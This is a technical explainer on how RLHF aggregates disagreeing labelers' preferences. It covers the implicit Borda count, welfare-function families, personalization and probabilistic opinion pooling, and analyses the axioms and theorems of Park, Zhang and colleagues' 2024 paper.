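# Kaiqing Zhang and coauthors on preference aggregation and truthful reporting in RLHF

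## Why one model needs a rule for disagreement, and what the 2024 paper proposes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer. The people who judge the responses, called labelers, often disagree. A developer who trains a single model on all their judgments settles those disagreements somehow, even if nobody decides how. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes explicit rules for settling them and a payment scheme to stop labelers from misreporting their preferences. The paper draws on social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision.

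### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF has two steps. A developer first shows labelers a prompt with two or more candidate responses, records which one they pick, and uses these choices to fit a reward function, which scores each response by how much people like it. The developer then treats the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. The reward function replaces the labelers in this second step, so its errors carry over to the policy.

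Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Plackett-Luce model, under which a labeler picks a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward $r$:

$$P(\text{pick } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{r(y_j)}}$$

With only two responses on offer this is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

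Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so a labeler picks them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time. If the labeler sees only the top two, the probability of picking the better one is 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. To fit a reward function, the developer works backwards, looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If response A wins 73% of its comparisons with response B, A's fitted reward is about 1 higher than B's.

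The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. That is harmless with one labeler, but less so when adding up or comparing the rewards of several. The inconsistency in people's choices also indicates how strong their preferences are. A labeler who picks A 95% of the time has a stronger preference (a gap of about 2.9) than one who picks it 73% of the time.

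### What a single reward function does with disagreement

The formula contains only one reward function, $r$, so a developer who fits it to pooled data from labelers with different tastes treats their disagreement as noise. A 73% win rate for A could mean that every labeler mildly prefers A, or that 73% of labelers always choose A and the rest always choose B. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases.

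*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this as "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but is not an input to the reward function, such as who the labeler is. In its example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This harms the students who needed the grant far more than it helps the majority.

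In a made-up example, 80% of labelers are high-income and each loses 1 unit of reward when a response mentions the grant, while each low-income labeler gains 10. Mentioning the grant then raises the average reward by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the labelers report only which response they prefer, and 80% prefer the one without the grant, so the fitted function scores that response higher by ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39.

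Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted function ranks responses by their Borda count. Under this old voting rule, an option earns one point on each ballot for every rival ranked below it, and the option with the most points wins. For RLHF, this amounts to scoring a response by the probability that a randomly drawn labeler prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The reason is short. Write $\hat r$ for the fitted reward and $p(a,b)$ for the share of labelers who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its observed wins:

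$$\sum_{b} \frac{e^{\hat r(a)}}{e^{\hat r(a)} + e^{\hat r(b)}} = \sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

If a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win on both sides, the left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(a)$ for every response $a$. A response with more observed wins therefore always gets a higher fitted reward, and the right side is the Borda count up to a constant factor.

Suppose three labelers rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority of three to two prefers A to both B and C, yet B collects 7 Borda points, A 6 and C 2. With A's reward fixed at 0, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these preferences gives B a reward of 0.31 and C −1.24, so RLHF would steer the policy toward B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of the field, singles out this failure of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other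 option head-to-head. It is arguable whether this is a failure here, since nobody ranks B last and a developer looking for a compromise might well want B. The problem is that RLHF would favor B without anyone having decided to seek a compromise.

The same election shows why labelers might lie. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, A wins with 6 points to C's 5 and B's 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness, long known in Borda count elections, carries over to RLHF.

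The theorem's proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs, and a reward function that can take any value on any response. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The 2026 survey also repeats a caution from Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast space of possible responses and changes while the data is being collected. The Borda count is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if people's rewards are spread in the same way around every response's average, the fitted function still ranks responses by average reward. The Pell Grant case goes wrong because the grant divides people far more than other topics do.

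Their experiments fit the theory. In a synthetic test, options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value, and an option above 0.8 was worth either double its value or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The expected worth of 0.9 is therefore 0.9, but its Borda count is only about 0.5, while an option at 0.7 has a Borda count of 0.8. The fitted rewards followed the Borda count closely. They also trained reward functions on a public dataset in which some labelers had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. On prompts written to trick a model into harmful answers, the function trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness data did so 3.7% of the time. The function trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. This last result is evidence that mixing two standards has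 a downside, but it is weak evidence for the Borda count in particular, since almost any kind of averaging would give a rate between the other two.

### Arrow's theorem and two ways round it

A developer who dislikes the Borda count might go looking for a better voting rule. There is a limit to how well that can go. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule for turning every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

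- if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- the group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two;
- no single person's ranking always decides the group's.

The Borda count violates the condition about pairs. In the election above, A beats B three to two if C is not on the list. When C is included, B finishes ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

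Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so Park and colleagues try to get around it by asking for richer feedback, in two forms. The first is numerical rewards. The developer estimates a separate reward function for each labeler and combines them using a rule from a family that runs from the worst-off labeler's reward, through the average, to the best-off labeler's. This allows the strong preference of a few to outweigh the mild preference of many, as it should have in the Pell Grant case. The second is probabilistic opinions. Each labeler gives probabilities over the candidate responses instead of a single choice, and the developer pools them into one set of probabilities. Park and colleagues designed their payment scheme for this second kind of feedback, charging labelers so that honest reporting is in their interest.

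Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when comparisons are anonymous and labelers always pick the response they like better, no method can recover the average reward in every case, however many comparisons there are. Park and colleagues avoid this result by tracking who made each choice and by assuming that each labeler chooses with Plackett-Luce noise, so that how often they choose one response over another measures how strongly they prefer it. Without that noise, the developer would learn only each labeler's ranking, which is the situation Arrow's theorem covers.

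### The authors and the history of the paper

The 2024 paper lists coauthors Chanwoo Park, Mingyang Liu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Kaiqing Zhang at the University of Maryland, College Park. Zhang is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at Maryland. According to his UMIACS staff page, *Kaiqing Zhang*, he works at the intersection of machine learning, reinforcement learning, game theory and control theory, with a focus on systems of many interacting agents. Labelers who distort their reports to influence a model are a natural problem for someone with that background.

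*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* went online on 30 April 2024, and the authors posted a revision on 27 May 2024. The abstract exists in two wordings. In the online listing the authors write that they combine reward models by "utilitarianism and Leximin"; in the abstract on the website of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, they write "social choice theory" instead. (The utilitarian rule ranks responses by the labelers' average reward. Leximin ranks them by the worst-off labeler's reward and breaks ties by the second worst-off, and so on.)

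ML Anthology's *Ozdaglar, Asuman E*, an author page in an index of machine-learning papers, lists the paper twice as an ICML 2024 workshop paper and shows no main-conference version, although the page includes entries up to 2026. Park's undated personal list puts it among the preprints, marked "Submitted" and with "Diverse Feedback" in the title instead of "Heterogeneous Feedback". That list includes papers from 2025, so the paper was apparently still under submission a year or more after it first appeared.

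### One shared model or many personal ones

A developer can avoid combining people's preferences by giving each person their own model. Half of the 2024 paper is about this approach. In one method, all labelers share a learned representation of responses, and each has individual weights on it; in the other, the developer sorts labelers into clusters and fits one reward model per cluster. The paper proves bounds on how much data each method needs. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) takes up this half and does not cover aggregation.

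Park and colleagues present personalization as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A single reward model fitted to everyone is biased because it misdescribes people who differ from most others. If there are many reward models, each is less certain because it learns from less data. They also study aggregation because developers already train and deploy single models, so a method that produces one model fits existing practice.

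Others want developers to stop training one model on everyone's combined preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that a model trained on averaged preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of labelers like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training favors directness, and the 40% get a model that suits them badly. Someone in the minority on formality, detail and style is poorly served on all three. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, similarly argue that averaging over real differences produces inaccurate rewards and poor results for subgroups. Gârbacea grants that the conditions of Arrow's theorem do not carry over directly to RLHF, and concludes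 from it only that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral about values.

Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized language models, but these gains don't establish Gârbacea's claim that personalization is a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and hurts nobody. LaMP tests whether a model can use a person's past writing and choices to predict more of the same, not whether anyone ends up worse off. The scarcity of data per person is also a problem, and is why Park and colleagues needed shared representations and clusters. Gârbacea has a stronger answer to the worry about scale, which is that engineers can already serve thousands of small per-user add-ons to a model from a single graphics processor.

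The objection to personalization that bears most on aggregation is the loss of shared standards. If every user has a different model, auditing the models and holding a company to account become hard, and a model that learns a person's weaknesses can exploit them. Gârbacea replies with "bounded personalization". Tone, length and level of expertise may adapt to the user, while value-laden topics need safeguards. The standards for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to third parties stay the same for everyone.

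That reply concedes more to the other side than the paper's title suggests. All the personal models would have to behave alike on harm and misinformation, and people disagree about what counts as either at least as much as they disagree about tone. Conitzer et al. (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that social choice theory is well placed to help with collective decisions about how models behave. Gârbacea would set the common limits through public deliberation that people can contest, much as legal systems do. But deliberation seldom ends in unanimity, and a developer who then uses labelers' judgments to train the limits into a model still needs a rule for combining those judgments.

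## Combining people's separate reward functions into one

Park and colleagues first estimate a separate reward function for each labeler and then merge them. Take one response, and let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be the rewards that $N$ labelers attach to it. Its combined reward is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

when $\alpha$ is not zero, and the plain average of the rewards when it is. The developer chooses $\alpha$, the aggregation parameter. If it is negative, $e^{\alpha r_i}$ is largest for the people with the lowest rewards, so they dominate the sum. If it is positive, the people with the highest rewards dominate.

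Suppose response X has a reward of 3 for the first person and 0 for the second, and response Y has a reward of 1 for each.

| α | Score of X | Score of Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | 3 | 1 | X |
| 1 | 2.36 | 1 | X |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | X |
| −1 | 0.64 | 1 | Y |
| −∞ | 0 | 1 | Y |

The winner changes at an α of about −0.48.

At α = 0 this is the utilitarian rule. As α goes to −∞, the formula approaches the lowest reward, which is maximin. Park and colleagues call this end "Leximin-based", but maximin ties (0, 5) with (0, 1), while Leximin prefers (0, 5). The label is partly justified because, for any two responses, a sufficiently negative α gives the same ranking as Leximin. But a developer who sets α to −∞ gets maximin, without Leximin's tie-breaking.

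### Testing the six axioms

Park and colleagues justify the formula with six axioms from social choice theory:

- Monotonicity: if one person's reward rises and nobody else's changes, the response gets better.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference who gets which reward.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: a person who likes two responses equally has no effect on which of them ranks higher.
- The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows, makes the response better.
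- Translation independence: adding the same constant to all rewards leaves the ranking unchanged.
- Continuity: small changes in rewards do not cause abrupt changes in the ranking.

According to the paper, only this family of rules and their increasing transformations satisfy all six. That is right for finite negative values of α, but not for the rest of the family.

The transfer principle requires (1, 1) to rank above (2, 0). With α = −1 the scores are 1 and 0.57, so the principle holds. With α = 0 they tie at 1, so the utilitarian rule satisfies only a weaker version, in which a transfer must not make things worse. With α = 1 the scores are 1 and 1.43, so the unequal response ranks higher. Maximin, at the far end of the family, violates monotonicity, because raising the second person's reward from 1 to 5 in the example above changes nothing. Leximin fixes that but violates continuity, because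 (0, 5) ranks above (0, 1) while (−0.001, 5) ranks below (0, 1).

So a developer who accepts the axioms should choose a finite negative α. The axioms don't determine which one, even though X wins at α = −0.4 and Y wins at α = −0.6.

### Changing the scale or shifting the zero

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, use a family of rules with a different invariance. In place of translation independence it has scale independence, so that multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. For $M$ parties with positive values $v_1,\dots,v_M$ the rule is

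$$W_\alpha(v)=\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha},\qquad \alpha\le 1,$$

with the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, at α = 0. The average sits at α = 1 in this family, and the minimum is again at −∞. Because the family stops at 1, it contains no rule that favors the better-off.

Rescaling all the rewards can change the winner under Park and colleagues' rule but not under Nash welfare, while adding a constant to them can change it only under Nash welfare. With α = −0.4, X beats Y by 1.07 to 1 under Park and colleagues' rule, but if all the rewards double, Y wins by 2 to 1.52. Under Nash welfare, Y wins by 1.5 to 1.32 if 0.5 is added to every reward, but X wins by 4.24 to 4 if 3 is added. Zhong and colleagues have to add a constant because their formula needs positive values. They acknowledge that it can change which policy is best even though it cancels out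 of every preference comparison. Their guarantees therefore hold only for the constant the developer has picked.

Here Park and colleagues' family of rules suits the data better. The Plackett-Luce model fixes the unit of reward but not the zero point, because choices depend only on the gaps between rewards. A rule that is unaffected by shifts in reward therefore relies less on information missing from the data. But their rule is unaffected only when everyone's rewards shift by the same amount, which causes a problem in the proof of their main theorem.

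### Scoring each response or the whole policy

Park and colleagues combine the rewards for each response first and then average over the responses that the policy gives. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do it the other way round. They compute each group's expected reward from the whole policy and maximize the lowest of these, minus the usual penalty for moving far from the original model. Leaving out the penalty, and taking the minimum rule in both cases, the two objectives are

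$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\min_i r_i(y)\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\ \min_i\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_i(y)\big].$$

Suppose three responses give two people rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). Park and colleagues' rule scores each response by its lower reward, which is 0, 0 and 0.4, so it picks the third. But a policy that flips a coin between the first two responses gives each person 0.5 on average, so it scores highest under the MaxMin-RLHF objective.

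Zhong and colleagues also score whole policies, but when they use reward functions, they allow only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. This rules out coin flips, but a policy can still take turns between people. If the same three responses are available on two equally common prompts, it can please the first person on one and the second person on the other, which again gives both 0.5.

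Neither order is clearly fairer. The coin flip gives both people more on average, but each response leaves one of them with nothing. That seems acceptable when the same people use a model thousands of times, but less so for a single important answer.

### From comparisons to a policy

The rule needs reward functions to work on, and the developer has only comparisons. Park and colleagues' procedure, their Algorithm 4, has three steps:

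1. Estimate the rewards. A pretrained model turns each response into a long list of numbers, and a shared representation $\psi$ condenses that list to $k$ numbers. Labeler $i$ has $k$ personal weights $\theta_i$, and their reward for response $y$ is the weighted sum $r_i(y)=\langle\psi(y),\theta_i\rangle$. The developer fits the representation and the weights to everyone's recorded choices.
2. Build a confidence set. This contains all the reward functions that are still plausible given the data, meaning those whose reward gaps on the compared pairs are close, on average, to the estimated gaps.
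3. Choose the policy that is best in the worst case. For each policy, the developer finds the plausible reward functions under which its combined reward, minus that of a reference policy, is lowest. The policy with the highest such figure wins.

The last step protects against responses that look good only because labelers rarely compared them with anything.

Theorem 4.1 in the paper bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of any target policy, including the best one. Let each labeler make $N_p$ comparisons. Leaving out constants and a small regularization term, the shortfall is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

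$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\log\mathcal{N}}{N N_p}+\frac{k+\log(N/\delta)}{N_p}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different reward functions the model can express, and $C$ is large if the comparisons cover the target policy's responses poorly. The first term is the error from learning the shared representation, which all $N N_p$ comparisons help reduce. The second is the error from learning each person's own weights, which only that person's comparisons help reduce. When the second term dominates, the error shrinks like $\sqrt{k/N_p}$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons from every labeler. The theorem assumes that the true rewards have the form in step 1 and that labelers differ enough for their weights to cover all $k$ directions.

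Theorem 4.2 gives a matching lower bound. Every method falls short by at least a constant times $\sqrt{k/N_p}$ in some cases, so no method has a better worst-case rate.

The upper and lower bounds match only loosely. Park and colleagues concede that with linear representations, their guarantee for personal models exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, and the same term appears in Theorem 4.1. Zhong and colleagues have the same gap in their bounds and link it to an open problem in statistics. The lower bound also makes sense only for a fixed number of labelers. Under the plain average, errors in different people's estimated rewards partly cancel, so adding labelers should help in a way neither theorem captures.

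### The constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Read closely, the proof of Theorem 4.1 has a gap that affects every α except 0. The proof has to show that if the estimates are accurate for each labeler, the combined reward is accurate too. For this it relies on the constant

$$C_\alpha=\max_{x,y,z,w}\frac{\left|(e^{\alpha x}-e^{\alpha y})-(e^{\alpha z}-e^{\alpha w})\right|}{\alpha\left|(x-y)-(z-w)\right|},$$

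where $x$ and $y$ stand for a labeler's true rewards for two responses, and $z$ and $w$ for the estimated ones. Park and colleagues state that $C_\alpha$ is finite, without giving an argument. Take α = 1 and $(x,y,z,w)=(1,0,0,-1)$. Both gaps are 1, so the denominator is zero, while the numerator is 1.72 − 0.63 = 1.09. Values close to these make the ratio as large as one likes. In other words, an estimate can get every gap right and still get the combined reward wrong.

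This happens because comparisons reveal each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Suppose the first person's rewards for responses a and b are 2 and 0, and the second person's are 0.5 and 1. The lowest reward is 0.5 for a and 0 for b, so the minimum rule picks a. If we add 3 to both of the first person's rewards, that person still prefers a by 2 and makes the same choices, but the lowest rewards are now 0.5 for a and 1 for b, so the rule picks b. The result also flips at α = −1, where a scores 0.99 to b's 0.38 before the change and 1.18 to b's 1.57 after it. Since both sets of rewards predict the same choices, the developer cannot learn which is right from more comparisons between a and b. Subtracting the reference policy's score, as in step 3, removes a constant that all labelers share but not one that differs between them.

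Adding 3 to one person's rewards does not change the utilitarian rule's ranking, because it raises both averages by 1.5. Unfortunately, the utilitarian rule is the only reasonable one with this property. Suppose a rule treats people symmetrically and its rankings do not change when a different constant is added to each person's rewards. If it ranked (1, −1) above (0, 0), then adding −1 to the first person's rewards and 1 to the second's would put (0, 0) above (−1, 1). But (−1, 1) ranks equal to (1, −1) by symmetry, so this contradicts the original ranking. The same argument rules out the opposite ranking, so the two must tie, and the rule cannot give any priority to the worse-off. Park and colleagues' formal statement of translation independence allows a different constant for each person. Taken literally, it would exclude every rule in their family except the average.

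For the theorem to hold for other values of α, the developer needs to know every labeler's reward for at least one response. They might decide that a refusal to answer is worth 0 to every labeler, and have labelers compare other responses with it. The hard cases behind Theorem 4.2 already contain such a response, with reward 0 for everyone. In some models, the formula sets the zero. If the representation is fixed and linear, and the comparisons vary in every direction, the gaps between rewards determine the weights, which determine the rewards themselves. But the zero then depends on how an engineer encoded the responses, which doesn't measure how well off anyone is.

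Park and colleagues also mention measuring each person's rewards relative to that person's own minimum, an option they left out of the paper. This removes the constant, but a labeler's standing then depends on the response they like least, even if no model would ever give it. All these repairs involve a judgment about how to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Chakraborty and colleagues also need such a judgment, because their objective compares reward levels between groups.

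Recent work on what comparisons can identify mostly concerns a different shortage, too little data from each person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, reports that more egalitarian objectives cannot be achieved with one comparison per annotator, even in restricted models. If certain structural conditions hold, a developer can recover the whole distribution of preferences by asking each annotator for two comparisons or for the best of three responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025 that binary comparisons cannot identify differing preferences but three-way or ranking feedback can. It adds that a developer should first check whether disagreement in the data reflects stable differences between people. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) cites the known result that, with a fixed dataset, no method can guarantee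 an option whose total welfare is within a constant factor of the best. It studies how few questions per voter are enough when the developer can choose the questions and keep drawing new voters.

Park and colleagues avoid this shortage by collecting many comparisons from each labeler. Richer feedback, such as picking the best of three responses, doesn't remove the unknown constant, because that choice also depends only on differences in reward. The survey's conclusion that two comparisons per annotator are enough to optimize any welfare function applies to linear models, in which the formula sets the zero point of everyone's reward.

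### What the experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues made the most direct measurements of a welfare rule. They used GPT-4 to simulate labelers from two groups with different tastes and trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, on the results. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. The policy trained on such a reward model beat the original model 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF raised these win rates to 57.5% and 60%. On two other pairs of groups, it raised the minority's win rate by about 10 points without lowering the majority's. The minority's win rate rose in all three cases, although the test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

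Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 parties, three prompts and nine possible responses. Their method, which tracks which party made each comparison and maximizes Nash welfare, came closer to the best policy than a pooled reward model at every sample size. The pooled model's shortfall remained large as the data grew, which is consistent with it being caused by missing information about who made each comparison rather than by too few comparisons. But the simulated choices followed the model that the method assumes, so the result is weak evidence about real labelers.

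Park and colleagues' only experiment on aggregation used three qualities of a summary in place of three people with different preferences. Labelers had rated summaries of Reddit posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The researchers combined the three rewards with α set to −∞, −1, 0, 1 and ∞, and trained a model to write summaries under each setting, leaving out the worst-case step because of the computation it required. The paper prints the summaries for the first five test posts but reports no scores for them. In one post, the poster's mother wakes the poster with a loud television. The summary at α = −∞, a setting that should protect whichever quality is weakest, wrongly says that the poster made the noise while asleep.

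## Asking labelers for probabilities and pooling them

In Park and colleagues' second approach, the developer pools the labelers' probabilistic opinions directly, without using reward functions. A labeler who gives an opinion of (0.6, 0.4) slightly prefers the first of two responses.

Park and colleagues give two reasons for asking labelers for probabilities: a single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, and a developer who pools opinions directly doesn't have to assume anything about how rewards turn into choices. If a labeler picks A 60% of the time, a developer would have to ask for about 100 choices to estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 points. A single reported probability could replace all those answers if the labeler can give it accurately.

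It isn't obvious what the reported probabilities should mean, though. Park and colleagues describe them as how much the labeler likes each response, but when they link opinions to rewards, they treat the probabilities as the labeler's chance of picking each one. A labeler who always picks A but likes it only slightly more than B might report (0.55, 0.45) under the first meaning and (1, 0) under the second.

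### Whether people can give such numbers

Park and colleagues write that developers can collect this feedback without much extra burden, but offer no evidence. The closest evidence is from image labeling, in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022), which asked 248 people what small, ambiguous photos showed. Participants gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second, and ticked any categories they could rule out. This took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single label in an earlier study. Image-recognition models trained on six such answers per image did about as well as models trained on 51 single labels per image, but the six answers took roughly 190 seconds of people's time, compared with 90 for the 51 labels.

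Those figures probably overstate the extra effort for RLHF, because a labeler comparing two responses gives only one number and has to read both responses anyway. Pooling may add more work than this, since it needs several people to judge the same prompt, whereas ordinary RLHF can use just one.

The stated probabilities added little in that study. When the researchers kept people's top two categories but ignored the probabilities, the models' error was 1.300 (±0.06), compared with 1.287 (±0.10) when they used both.

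The evidence on reliability is mixed. Collins and colleagues found no significant variation when people saw the same image twice, although the repeats came within one batch of 27 images. They also warn that "50%" may mean different things to different people. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) did not ask for numerical estimates, citing research that people give poorly calibrated ones. Their 480 participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit that an image might show.

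Another option is to correct the numbers afterwards. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) adjusts each person's stated confidence according to how often others agreed with them at that level of confidence. This makes sense if there is a right answer, but with preferences it would treat unusual taste as unreliability and give less weight to people in the minority.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Even someone with a steady opinion of (0.8, 0.2) would agree with themselves only 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. People repeated their choice 73.9% of the time if they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly" better. This suggests that people's reports of strength carry some information,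 though the gap has a standard error of about 11 points. The result doesn't come close to showing that anyone can tell a 1% preference from a 5% one.

### The pooling rule

Let $P_i(a)$ be the probability that labeler $i$ gives to response $a$. The pooled probability is

$$\mathrm{Pool}_\alpha(a)=\frac{\left(\sum_{i}P_i(a)^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}\left(\sum_{i}P_i(a')^{\alpha}\right)^{1/\alpha}}$$

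when α is not zero. At α = 0 the developer takes the geometric mean of the labelers' probabilities for each response (with two labelers, the square root of their product) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), the rule gives:

| α | What it takes for each response | Before rescaling | Pooled opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | average | 0.40, 0.60 | (0.40, 0.60) |
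| 0 | geometric mean | 0.35, 0.57 | (0.38, 0.62) |
| −∞ | lowest probability | 0.20, 0.40 | (1/3, 2/3) |

The three results are close together here, but they differ more when a labeler reports a very small probability. Suppose the second labeler gives the first response 5%. The pooled probability for that response is then 0.33 at α = 1, 0.22 at α = 0 and 0.11 at α = −∞. If the labeler says 1% instead, the average (α = 1) falls only to 0.31, while the other two fall to 0.11 and 0.02. So the rules with low α depend most on very small probabilities, which people are least likely to get right.

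When α is zero or negative, a labeler who reports a probability of exactly zero for an option vetoes it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, exclude zeros from geometric pooling because if every option gets a zero from somebody, the pooled values are all zero and can't be rescaled into probabilities. A developer could set a minimum of, say, 1%, but the choice of minimum would affect the results.

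### When a response joins or leaves the list

Park and colleagues note that the geometric rule satisfies a condition called external Bayesianity. It requires that, when everyone receives the same new information, the result be the same whether people update their opinions before the developer pools them or the developer pools first and then updates the result. Updating multiplies each person's probability for $a$ by a number $L(a)$, which measures how well the information fits $a$, and then rescales. Under the geometric rule, $L(a)$ factors out, and each person's rescaling cancels because it affects all responses equally. In an average, the rescaling doesn't cancel because different people rescale by different amounts. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, cite a 1964 theorem by Madansky that no weighted average satisfies the condition in general unless one person has all the weight.

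Dietrich and List defend the condition by arguing that without it, someone could sway the group by choosing when to release information. For RLHF, a more practical reason is that the list of candidate responses is somewhat arbitrary. Removing a response is a kind of update that sets its probability to zero and leaves the odds among the rest unchanged.

Suppose one labeler assigns probabilities of 45%, 5% and 50% to responses A, B and C, and another assigns 18%, 72% and 10%. Averaging puts B ahead of A, by 38.5% to 31.5%. Without C, the first labeler would give A and B 90% and 10%, the second would give them 20% and 80%, and A would win by 55% to 45%. The result changes because the first labeler put half their probability on C, which left less to support A against B. Under the geometric rule, A gets 1.5 times B's probability with or without C. This independence from C resembles Arrow's condition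 about pairs, which the Borda count violates.

Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that external Bayesianity is always desirable. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday. When they learn that it did, the one who thought so has the better track record and arguably deserves more weight from then on, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same. The objection applies if labelers are judging facts. But a labeler who likes short answers hasn't predicted anything, so no later evidence could show that they are a better judge of their own taste.

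Private information is a more serious problem. Dietrich and List argue that if several experts are each 90% sure based on separate evidence, the group should be more than 90% sure. In RLHF, three labelers might each find a different factual error in the same response. No rule in Park and colleagues' family can add up their evidence, because when all labelers report the same opinion, the rule returns that opinion.

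### How pooling relates to combining rewards

By Theorem 4.3 in the paper, if labelers choose according to the Plackett-Luce model, pooling their opinions at some α gives the same probabilities as combining their rewards at that α and then applying the Plackett-Luce formula to the combined reward.

Averaging people's probabilities corresponds to α = 1, a setting that favors the better-off and violates the transfer principle, even though averaging looks like the utilitarian rule. The utilitarian rule, α = 0, corresponds to the geometric mean. Ordinary RLHF also corresponds to α = 1, at least for any single pair of responses. If labelers pick with the probabilities they would have reported, the share of picks that response A receives is the average of those probabilities.

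The theorem's condition is too weak. Park and colleagues state it for labelers who "share a common lower bound" on their rewards, but their proof switches to a common upper bound and then assumes something stronger than either. If $R_i(a)$ is labeler $i$'s reward for response $a$ and $S_i=\sum_a e^{R_i(a)}$, then $P_i(a)=e^{R_i(a)}/S_i$. When $S_i$ is the same for everyone, it cancels when the developer rescales, and the theorem follows. Otherwise, pooling effectively subtracts a different constant, $\log S_i$, from each person's rewards.

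For the earlier opinions (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), setting each reward to the logarithm of the probability gives (−0.51, −0.92) for the first labeler and (−1.61, −0.22) for the second. The exponentials of each labeler's rewards sum to 1. The lower rewards in each position are −1.61 and −0.92, which the Plackett-Luce formula turns into (1/3, 2/3), in agreement with the theorem. Adding 3 to both of the first labeler's rewards changes neither opinion, so the pooled opinion at α = −∞ is still (1/3, 2/3). But the lower rewards are now both the second labeler's, and the formula turns them into (0.2, 0.8).

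Giving both labelers the same minimum reward doesn't help. Rewards of (0.41, 0) and (0, 1.39) produce the same two opinions, but the lowest reward for each response is 0, so the result is (0.5, 0.5). The theorem holds without any condition on the sums only at α = 0, because the constants then shift every response's average reward equally.

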